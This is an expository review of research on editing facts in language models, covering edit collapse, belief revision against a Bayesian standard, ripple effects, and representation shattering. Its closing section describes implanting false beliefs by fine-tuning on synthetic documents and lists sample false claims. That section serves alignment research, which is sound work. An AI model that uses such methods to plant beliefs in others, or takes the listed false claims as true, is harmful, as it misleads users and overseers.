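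Several methods try to repair the damage after each edit. Gu and colleagues (2024), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that editing harms a model's general abilities and proposed setting the smallest entries of each update to zero. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, corrections of this kind delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that general abilities depend heavily on the input directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Their method, REVIVE, protects them, and they report that it preserved much of the models' general ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

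### Longer answers and specialised knowledge

Most of these scores come from the probability of a few words after a short prompt, but people usually want more from a model than that. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write whole passages about the subject of an edit and something closely connected to it. For instance, after editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they asked for an article on the tower and another on the Champ de Mars, the park in Paris where it stands.

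Readers rated passages from a ROME-edited model, from the unedited model, and from human writers who wrote as if the edit were true. The ROME-edited model scored below the unedited one on almost every measure except staying on topic and reflecting the edit. Its loss of consistency with the truth came from the edit rather than from the task of including a false fact, since the human writers also included that fact and still got more of the other facts right.

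A larger automatic comparison covered 300 edits. ROME and MEMIT often did best on the usual short tests, but models edited with them wrote passages that contradicted other true facts, and one another, more than those from other methods. Putting the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights kept the passages about as consistent as an unedited model's, but they reflected the new fact less reliably. Across methods, short-test scores had little or no correlation with the quality of longer text.

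Suresh and Hariharan found the same gap with AlphaEdit. Their edited models matched the published probability scores but wrote incoherent text. They found and fixed a fault in the code that generates text, which helped the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. They could not establish whether another fault remained or the edits had damaged the models' ability to write, and the original paper's high scores don't rule out such damage.

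Specialised material is harder too. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) built a test from medical knowledge and made up to 100 edits in sequence, which is few by the standards of CounterFact. MEMIT declined quickly, while AlphaEdit kept moderate accuracy. Fine-tuning with LoRA did worst. It had done well on single edits, but its accuracy was close to zero after 50 to 100 updates. This reverses the early zsRE result, where fine-tuning easily beat ROME. The most likely reason is that the zsRE experiment trained on all 10,000 facts together, while the medical one made its edits one after another.

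## Do related beliefs follow an edit? A test against a Bayesian reasoner

To test whether a model's related beliefs follow an edit, a researcher must know which ones should change and by how much. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that nobody has a general way to determine this. They regard editing a fact as belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution, and model editing faces the same difficulties.

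The classical theory of belief revision, called AGM after its three authors' initials, dates from 1985. Under this theory, an agent should keep its beliefs logically consistent and, when new information contradicts them, give up the ones that explain least. The agent either holds a belief or doesn't. In Bayesian theories, an agent instead has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and revises them by the rules of probability. Hase and colleagues adopt the Bayesian standard but list 12 open problems in editing language models.

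### What an edit should change

In a Bayesian theory, the right conclusion depends on background beliefs as well as on the evidence. In the raven paradox, "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. How strong that evidence is depends on how many objects nobody has looked at yet. If every raven so far has been black and the apple is the last unseen object, it proves the claim, but with billions of objects left it is extremely weak evidence. Two people who disagree about the number of objects can therefore see the same apple and rationally reach different conclusions. An edited model that gives a surprising answer may likewise be reasoning well from unusual background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this.

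New information can also fit many possible worlds. Suppose an editor teaches a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Denying a true statement raises the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be any of many others.

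Developers might want a model to accept any correction they make to its beliefs, which Hase and colleagues call complete corrigibility. A demanding test would change one of the model's most basic beliefs, but nobody can list the consequences of such an edit, so the test would have no answer key. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought cheese home and reported it as rock. Developers may also want a model to resist some changes, such as fine-tuning meant to remove its safety training, but an edit that consists only of "The Space Needle is in London" contains no information about who is making the claim or whether to trust them.

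Even ordinary facts have uncertain consequences. If biologists discover a new species and classify it as a vertebrate, the classification affects the probability that it is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. If half of them say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

### Whether a model has beliefs to revise

All of these problems rest on the assumption that a language model has beliefs. A model learns from text by many authors, and some researchers think it is better described as an agent simulator, which imitates whichever author suits the context. A simulator may have no view of its own about where the Eiffel Tower is, and may place it differently when continuing a guidebook than when continuing a fantasy novel. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit has changed, and the edit may not carry over when the model imitates a different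 author. Later training for truthful answers pushes a model towards a single consistent view, but nobody knows how far.

A model with beliefs of its own might still lack a way to revise them. Its original training text and the human ratings that developers use afterwards are both fixed, and neither requires the model to adjust the rest of its knowledge when it learns something new. A few steps of gradient descent can teach a model that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*, but Hase and colleagues see no reason why those steps should trigger a rational update to everything else it has learned about her. As contrary evidence, they mention that models sometimes learn more from training sources that have proved informative.

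Models can also revise their answers in response to evidence in the prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models did this more consistently with Bayes' theorem. However, in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models of several families and release years diverged widely from a Bayesian reasoner, giving the true hypothesis a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than the reasoner did. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models against the classical postulates of belief revision and found that they usually accepted new information and stayed consistent, but gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Any ability models have to revise beliefs is therefore rough, and because it operates on text in the prompt, a change to the weights may not trigger it at all.

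It is also unclear where to look for a model's confidence. A model could express 80% confidence by giving "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8, or by writing "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 1. An edit may change one of these without changing the other.

### An artificial world with known answers

Hase and colleagues had no answer key for how a model should respond to an edit, so they invented a world in which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They took names and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and arranged ten relations in five pairs so that one property makes another more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, so occupation is "downstream" of education.

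From this they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens covering 100,000 facts, in bare sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Each fact has ten sentences, at least six of which give the main answer, while the others may give a different one. The corpus also contains sentences that label such claims true or false, or combine them with "and", "or" and "not". They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on this corpus until it could recall more than 90% of the facts.

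They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, mostly by counting. To find the probability that Arthur Green went to a particular school, it counts the sentences that place him there, adds one, and divides by the total for all schools (after adding one to each of those counts too). It then calculates the probability of each job by averaging over the schools he might have attended:

p(job) = Σ p(job | school) × p(school)

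The sum runs over all the schools. The probability of a job given a school comes from counts pooled across everyone who might have gone there.

Suppose there are only two schools and two jobs. Eight sentences say Arthur attended an architecture school, and two say he attended a law school. Adding one to each count gives 9 and 3, so the probabilities are 9/12 = 0.75 and 3/12 = 0.25. For people from the architecture school, all eight sentences about jobs say "architect". Again adding one to each count, the probability of being an architect is 9/10. For people from the law school, one sentence says "architect" and seven say "politician", so the probability is 2/10. The probability that Arthur is an architect is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

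Now an edit states that Arthur attended the law school. The Bayesian model treats this as extra sightings of the sentence, just enough to raise its probability to at least 0.95. Here that takes 168 sightings, because (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 171/180 = 0.95. If the pooled job counts stay the same, the probability that he is an architect becomes 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235.

| Claim about Arthur | Before the edit | After the edit |
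|---|---|---|
| Attended the architecture school | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Attended the law school | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Is an architect | 0.725 | 0.235 |
| Is a politician | 0.275 | 0.765 |

The most likely job has changed from architect to politician, though neither is certain. A language model that learned about the law school but kept its old probability for "architect" would be wrong by 0.725 − 0.235 = 0.49. Hase and colleagues measured errors this way and averaged them.

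### What the edits changed

The team created 5,000 test cases and, for each edit, compared the language model's answers and probabilities with the Bayesian model's. The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a downstream question. The first four rows give the share of answers that matched the Bayesian model's, and the last two give average errors, where lower is better.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
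|---|---|---|
| Match on the edited sentence | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Match on the downstream fact | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Match on another subject, same relation | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Match on another subject, downstream relation | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability error on the downstream fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| True/false incoherence | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Every edit worked on the sentence it targeted and left other subjects almost unaffected, so the edits would have passed the usual tests. But the model almost never got the downstream answer right.

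The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 mostly reflects a change in the correct answer rather than damage to the model. A model that kept calling Arthur an architect would match the Bayesian model before the edit but not after. Across all the edits, including those that should have left the downstream fact unchanged, the match on that fact fell only from 0.93 to 0.76.

One reason may be that the language model never connected the two facts. Hase and colleagues separately examined edits that corrected facts the model had failed to learn. Before these edits, the model was always wrong about the fact being edited but always right about the possible downstream fact. If it had worked out people's jobs from their schools, it should have made mistakes about both. It seems to have memorised each fact separately, which was easier because every fact had ten sentences of its own in the corpus. If so, editing one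 fact had no way to change the other, and a different editing method might have done no better.

The Bayesian standard is also specific to this artificial world. Its formula predicts a person's job only from the schools they may have attended, and sentences about that person's own job count only as part of the pooled totals. In one of the paper's examples, an edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied, and her most likely occupation changes from Hollywood producer to politician. In real life, someone who knew that she produced films would still believe it after learning that she had attended a different university. The language model does fail to follow the artificial world's rules, but outside that world its answer would sometimes be the sensible one. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models could serve as the standard.

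The team used LoRA, not ROME, to make rank-one changes to the MLP down-projection matrices, with 40 steps of gradient descent on the edited sentence. They describe this as extremely similar to ROME in their setting, partly because the artificial language has no paraphrases for ROME to use. But gradient descent determined the whole change, so this is fine-tuning on a single sentence rather than a weight edit, and it offers only indirect evidence about ROME.

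The true/false result needs similar caution. It compares the probability the model gives to "law school" as Arthur's place of education with the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether the statement that he studied there is true. In a coherent model the two would be equal, but they already differed by 0.38 on average before the edits. The edits widened this gap by raising the first probability without raising the second to match. The errors on sentences with "and", "or" and "not" were also substantial beforehand and barely changed. The model was too small to have learned much logic, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

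### Ripple effects in real models

Researchers had already found that edits to ordinary language models often fail to spread. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits based on Wikidata. A ripple effect is a change that follows from an edit, such as a change in a footballer's league when they join a new team. The benchmark checks facts up to two steps away from the edit. One example edit gives the musician Prince a fictional brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

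| Test | What a coherent model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
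| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND (an earlier method that trains a helper network to modify gradients) ranged from 38% to 66%. The models nearly always applied the new fact to an alias, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. It scored 37.6% on relation specificity, which means it often changed facts that should have stayed the same. Logical generalisation was especially poor for well-known subjects, perhaps because so many other facts depend on them. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

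The team examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA-7B. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it named the wrong thing or produced unrelated text.

Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA. The model could evidently draw many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so the weakness lay in how the edit stored the fact. This fits Pinter and Elhadad's argument, in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, that direct editing can't be trusted as a systematic remedy for factual errors. One alternative they discuss is retrieval, in which a system looks up facts in an outside source. Hase and colleagues disagree, because they think developers will need control over individual beliefs inside a model.

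### Getting the consequences to follow

Several recent methods spread an edit to related beliefs better, though some of the gains on RippleEdits are easier to achieve than they look. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that the answers to 31.9% of the benchmark's test questions appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get these right by repeating what it has just learned. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a small Llama model on each new fact, its score on such questions rose from 11.6% to 76.0%. Its score fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on questions about consequences whose answers were not in the edit.

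PropMEND extends MEND's helper network, which modifies the gradient from fine-tuning on a new fact. It trains the network to make changes that let the edited model answer questions about the fact's consequences. PropMEND scored 22.4% on the harder questions, the same as putting the fact in the prompt, while MEMIT scored 12.7%. On a second dataset, built around entities the model already knew, PropMEND answered 64.0% of propagation questions when the relations and entities were familiar from its training, but only 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar ones. It may have learned to propagate certain kinds of facts rather than to revise beliefs in general.

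A weight edit can also include the consequences explicitly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which uses logical rules to list related facts that should change, and adds a list of facts that should stay the same. JNO then chooses new values for all the changing facts together. One penalty discourages large changes to a fact whose key has nearly the same direction as a key to be preserved. Another discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, since a single matrix can't easily map nearly identical inputs to very different outputs. Finally, JNO uses AlphaEdit's formula to calculate the new weights.

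On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. Both methods received the same lists of related facts, so the gain came from how JNO handled them. JNO doesn't make an edit when it can't find suitable values, which happened about 4% of the time, and its success rate on the edited facts was 96.2%, against AlphaEdit's 99.2%. But a person or program has to work out the consequences of each edit in advance. This is feasible for siblings and football teams, but Arthur Green's job is only probable given his school, and nobody can list everything that would follow if the Moon were made of cheese.

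A model can state a new fact and still fail to use it. To directly answer "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?", for example, a model has to identify the country, which the question doesn't name, and then recall who leads it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that ROME can fail here because the new fact becomes available too late in the network, where the later layers lack the information needed for the next step. Their remedy, redundant editing, makes more than one edit for the same fact. It raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but made the edits less specific and the text less natural.

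In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found a similar problem with fine-tuning. Suppose a model learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. Shi examined the activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of", in the middle layers where the next step of recall begins. After fine-tuning, these activations were no closer to the original model's representation of Japan than before, even though the model now answered "Japan" when asked directly. Replacing them with that representation raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-step questions from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, so the model could still do the second step once it had the right country.

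Shi's method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds a term to the fine-tuning objective:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation vector at the end of the descriptive phrase, and e is the original model's vector for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Another term keeps the vectors for a few other people's countries from changing. After training with LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 71% of 213 two-step questions, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Before this training, it correctly answered 54% on the same chains with its original facts. LEGIBLE therefore raised accuracy on these questions above the original model's, but it preserved only 66% of the answers about other subjects with the same relation.

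These tests require an immediate answer, but letting a model reason step by step does not reliably make up for a weak edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) compared eight editing methods on 3,000 questions that needed two to four steps. Written reasoning substantially improved the paper's own method, but it lowered the accuracy of three others, including a form of fine-tuning, regardless of how many steps the question needed.

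AlphaEdit did better than ordinary fine-tuning on Shi's 213 questions, scoring between 46% and 53% across three models, and it preserved at least 93% of the answers about other facts. But its edits depend on the question naming the subject. When a question only described the subject, for example by calling Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records", the edited models answered correctly between 2% and 12% of the time.

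## How fact edits distort internal representations

*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, by Kento Nishi and colleagues, proposes an explanation, based on what an edit does inside the network, for why edited models get so many answers about related beliefs wrong. Language models often represent related things as points on a regular shape, such as a ring for the months of the year. Changing one fact requires moving one point, which can break up the rest of the shape. The paper calls this representation shattering. Most of the evidence comes from a small transformer in an artificial world, where the researchers knew what shape to expect.

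### A world of three rings

The world contains 2,048 entities, which are just numbers. Nishi and colleagues arranged them in three rings, shuffling them separately for each, so an entity's neighbours in one ring can't be used to predict its neighbours in the others. Each ring has eight relations, covering the entities one to four places away in each direction. "I_C2", for example, means "two places clockwise in ring I". The 24 relations and 2,048 entities give 49,152 facts.

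Facts within a ring depend on one another. If entity 7 is one place clockwise from entity 3, then 3 is one place anticlockwise from 7, and the next entity clockwise from 7 is two places clockwise from 3. A model that has learned the ring can infer facts that were not in its training data.

The team trained a two-layer transformer on 100 million random walks through these facts and tested it in three ways. Direct recall covers facts from the training data. For logical inference, the team left out one direction of some facts, so the model has to infer that 3 comes before 7 from the training fact that 7 comes after 3. Compositional inference uses pairs of relations that never appeared together in training. Before editing, accuracy in all three rings was between 94% and 99% on recall and logical inference, and between 79% and 94% on compositional inference.

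The rings also appeared in the activations. The team took the output of the second attention layer for each entity and plotted it with Isomap, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while preserving distances along the surface they lie on. By the end of training, the points formed a closed loop, with the entities in the same order as in the ring. The loop appeared only at the relation token, because the tokens before it don't specify which ring the question is about.

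In the editing experiments, each ring takes each of three roles in turn. The editor changes a fact in the edit ring and may use facts from the retain ring to limit side effects, but it uses nothing from the test ring. The distance of an edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one, counted the shorter way around the edit ring.

### Measuring the distortion

To measure shattering, Nishi and colleagues compare the distances between entities before and after an edit:

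R(D∗) = ‖D∗ − D∅‖F / ‖D∅‖F

D∅ is a table of the distances between the activation vectors of every pair of entities in the original model, and D∗ is the same table for the edited model. ‖·‖F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is therefore the size of the change in the distances, relative to the size of the distances themselves.

If four entities are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 and an edit moves them all to one point, every distance between them becomes zero and R is 1. If the edit instead swaps the entities at two neighbouring corners, the points still form a square, but R is about 0.29 because it depends on which entity is at which corner. If the edit shifts or rotates all four points together, no distance changes and R is 0.

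### How the damage grows with distance

The team made corrective edits, which fix a fact the model had learned wrongly, and counterfactual edits, which replace a right answer with a wrong one. They tested 25 counterfactual edits at each distance, using ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET (a related method from 2024). The table shows the average change in direct recall on the test ring, in percentage points.

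| Editor | Corrective | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

ROME damaged the test ring about as much as the ring it edited, and using the retain ring to limit side effects did little to protect that ring. At distance 2, ROME lowered scores by 67.0 points in the edit ring and 66.7 in the retain ring. Scores for compositional inference fell even more, by 74.9 points in the test ring.

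Corrective edits also did harm, even though the new facts fit the ring perfectly, so an edit can damage a model without contradicting the rest of its knowledge. Some corrections left the loop intact and accuracy high, while others badly damaged both. Across these edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

For counterfactual edits with ROME, R in the test ring rose from 1.84 at distance 1 to 21.89, 26.52 and 28.68 at the longer distances. The paper doesn't state whether these are ratios or percentages. Percentages seem more likely, since a ratio of 1.84 would be a very large distortion for edits that lowered accuracy by less than two points.

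The other methods distorted the rings less. At distances 2 to 4, their values of R in the test ring were between 5.75 and 8.35. Nishi and colleagues conclude that shattering grows with distance for all four methods, but after the jump between distances 1 and 2, R kept rising steadily only for ROME. MEMIT's R rose from 7.49 to 8.35 and then dropped to 7.70, while its accuracy continued to fall.

R is also unreliable for comparing editors. MEMIT at distance 4 lost more accuracy than ROME at distance 2, although its distortion was about a third as large.

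### Why moving one point moves others

Suppose that a layer's keys for the twelve months lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), and that the layer returns every key unchanged. An editor uses ROME to send January's key k∗ to a new place on the circle, v∗. Because the keys are spread evenly, the matrix C in ROME's formula treats every direction alike and cancels out, which leaves

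W′ = W + (v∗ − k∗)k∗ᵀ.

The output for any other month's key k therefore shifts by (v∗ − k∗)(k∗·k), where k∗·k is the cosine of the angle between that month and January. February, 30 degrees away, shifts 87% as much as January. March shifts half as much as January, and April doesn't shift at all. July, 180 degrees away, shifts as much as January but in the opposite direction.

| January moves to the place of | The ring becomes | R | R if only January had moved |
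|---|---|---|---|
| February | an ellipse, 58% as wide as it is long | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| March | an ellipse, 27% as wide as it is long | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| April | a straight line | 0.46 | 0.23 |

In the last row, February and March are at exactly the same point, as are August and September, so no later layer can distinguish the months in either pair from this output alone. The right-hand column shows that even a perfect edit would change R somewhat, because the target itself moves. This effect is a substantial part of the total with twelve months, but a very small part with 2,048 entities.

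The circle doesn't fully explain the damage in the artificial world. On an evenly spaced circle of 2,048 points, a move of four places is less than one degree, which should do hardly any harm. Either the transformer's loop is far more folded than a circle, or the editors made much larger changes than the new answers required. The paper doesn't explain why the damage jumps between distances 1 and 2.

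The transformer's residual stream also has only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities and three rings, so many facts have to share directions. This may be why one edit could ruin an unrelated ring. Larger models have more dimensions. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL lowered performance on similar subjects by less than three percentage points, so the 70-point losses don't carry over to models of that size.

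Real models show signs of the same leakage, though. Huang and colleagues found that facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, and when many such facts lay close together. Edits spread better to related facts that should change when the keys were moderately close, but very close keys could hinder this if the facts needed different new answers. These patterns are correlational, because the researchers compared naturally occurring groups of facts and did not alter how close the keys were.

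Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer another reason why a small edit might distort representations. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. For each direction k, they calculate

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

Here cₖ is the change the edit makes along that direction, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of the original activations along it, measured over n inputs. If activations typically measure 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a shift of 0.05 is negligible in the first and five times the normal signal in the second. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, σ was about 128 million times as large for the strongest direction as for the weakest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were in the weak directions, as the formula predicts. Even a single edit often produced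 changes larger than the original signal in many of these weak directions.

But weak directions, which have almost no signal, may barely affect what the model writes, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that they carry meaning. Changes in these directions would barely affect R(D∗), since distances between entities depend mostly on the strong directions. An edit can therefore look mild on R(D∗) even when it looks severe on the other measure.

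### Months and cities in larger models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in the language models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Nishi and colleagues used the same style of question to test edits to facts about months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each edit completed a sentence such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of" with an answer one, two or three months too early. They used all twelve starting months with gaps of eight, nine and ten months, which made 36 edits for each size of error. They applied the edits with MEMIT in batches of four.

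As the distance grew, the ring of months at layer 19 became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, gradually fell. The ring broke up in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, whose architecture doesn't use attention. Mamba has no reasoning scores because it isn't trained to follow instructions.

At each distance, the edits all moved the answer back by the same number of months. Rotating the whole ring by that amount would have accommodated them without changing the distances between months. The distortion therefore seems to come from how MEMIT stores new answers, not from a conflict between those answers and a circular arrangement.

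The team also tried facts that form a tree, with 25 cities belonging to five European countries. The activations of GPT-2 XL showed no recognisable tree, but some countries lay closer to a city than others. When ROME edited the model to place Paris in Spain or the United Kingdom, the points for all the cities and countries collapsed inwards. The edit to the United Kingdom, which was further from Paris in the model's activations, distorted them more. Across all 25 cities, the ratio of R for the furthest country to R for the nearest averaged 1.15. This is weak evidence that more distant edits distort more, partly because averaging ratios exaggerates differences. If one city gave a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of ½, the average would be 1.25, even though the two effects were equal and opposite.

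Long runs of edits shift representations in large models as well. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared the activations of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 factual prompts before and after 3,000 CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit shifted them markedly, whereas the paper's own method, DeltaEdit, shifted them only slightly. The comparison uses t-SNE plots, which keep near neighbours together but can misrepresent larger distances, so it doesn't give a figure comparable with R.

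Some change in the activations is necessary, and a measure of total change can't distinguish useful change from damage. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) edited the circuit, or connected set of components, that a model uses for multi-step questions. The edited model's activations differed more and more from the original's in the later layers, but the new intermediate answer also became much more prominent there. Its median rank in the final layer, among all possible tokens ordered by how strongly the activations favoured them, improved from 1,072 to 34.

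*ManiEdit* (2026), an editor for longer passages of text, is designed to make that separation in advance. It treats an edit as moving a small region of the representation space, and is meant to do this without distorting the rest of the space or disturbing earlier edits.

### Whether the distortion causes the damage

The edits certainly caused the loss of accuracy in the artificial world, because nothing else about the model had changed. It is less certain that they did so by distorting the rings. The 90% figure is a correlation, and a bad edit could distort the rings and reduce accuracy through separate mechanisms.

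The best evidence for a causal link is that Nishi and colleagues chose the edit distances themselves, and longer distances brought more distortion and lower accuracy. They regard this as close to an intervention on the geometry, though not as formal proof. But changing the distance may also change other things, such as the size of the weight update. The paper doesn't include a more direct test, which would repair the rings in an edited model without removing the new fact and then check whether accuracy recovered.

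Applying the result to large models also assumes that the model uses the ring to work out its answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for calendar months. It found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by ordinary base-10 addition, using the same mechanism as for numbers, weekdays and hours. The model turns the sum back into a position on a circle only in late layers. This evidence is causal, since copying activations between plain sums and questions about months changed the answers in predictable ways.

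The ring in Llama may therefore be how the model expresses its answer, and a broken ring may be a symptom of damage elsewhere. Edits to months could also lower reasoning scores by disturbing the shared addition mechanism, whether or not they broke the ring.

### Geometry after fine-tuning

Nishi and colleagues mention fine-tuning on synthetic documents as a promising alternative to direct editing, but they did not measure R after fine-tuning their model on the same facts. Other studies allow only a rough comparison of the two methods.

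Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how far editing and fine-tuning moved activations in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2. They used 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from other tasks. Fine-tuning moved the activations further than editing did, and in every layer, while editing mainly affected the edited layers and those after them. Fine-tuning and editing moved the activations in almost unrelated directions.

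On this measure, editing looks gentler than fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning used question-answering tasks unrelated to the edited facts, so the two methods made different changes. Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each vector moved rather than how the distances between vectors changed. If fine-tuning shifted every vector by the same amount in the same direction, the movement could be large and R would still be zero.

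Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning fits new items into a structure that a model has already learned. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data identified the cities only by code numbers and never gave their coordinates, but the model's activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

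Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a single task that included them. He mixed in some of the original training data so that the model wouldn't forget the real cities. A model fine-tuned on angles could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but one fine-tuned on distances could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on two tasks together generally gave worse results than expected if one of them was distance.

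The activations showed a similar difference. Park trained a linear probe to read the coordinates of 4,000 real cities and applied it to the cities of Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included the distance task, which suggests that the model had not represented the new cities in the same way as the real ones. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

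Since Park chose the fine-tuning tasks, the experiment shows that the choice of data affects whether new cities join the map, but not why the distance task is so harmful. When he trained separate models on one task each, the distance model's representations were unusually different from the others', but he treats this as a warning sign, not a demonstrated cause. Adding cities is also easier than changing facts about existing ones, because nothing already on the map has to move.

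The result of an edit may depend on the model's existing representations as well as on the data. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) found that fine-tuning could spread an edit to related facts when the model already had a bilinear structure. In this structure, a matrix for each relation links the vectors of the related entities.

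## Implanting a belief by weight edit and by training on documents

The fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME used only one sentence for each fact. To implant a belief, a developer can instead train the model on thousands of varied documents that treat the claim as true, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with stating the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

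They judged the methods by belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. Belief depth has three parts. Generality means the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. Robustness means the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it. Internal representation means the activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true claims.

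Generality is close to belief coherence, and robustness is a kind of behavioural consistency. The definition's internal part is narrower than representational coherence, because it covers how true a claim looks in the activations but not the distances between related things. The definition doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs, since it only compares implanted facts with ordinary ones.

### Twenty-four false facts and three methods

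Slocum and colleagues wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which each false claim is true. The description settles consequences that a bare claim leaves open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the length of a year might change, or something might keep it the same. The 24 claims fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model knows. (The cutoff is the date at which the model's training text ends.)

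| Class | Number | Example | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training text |
| After cutoff | 5 | A December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | Contradicts nothing in the training text |

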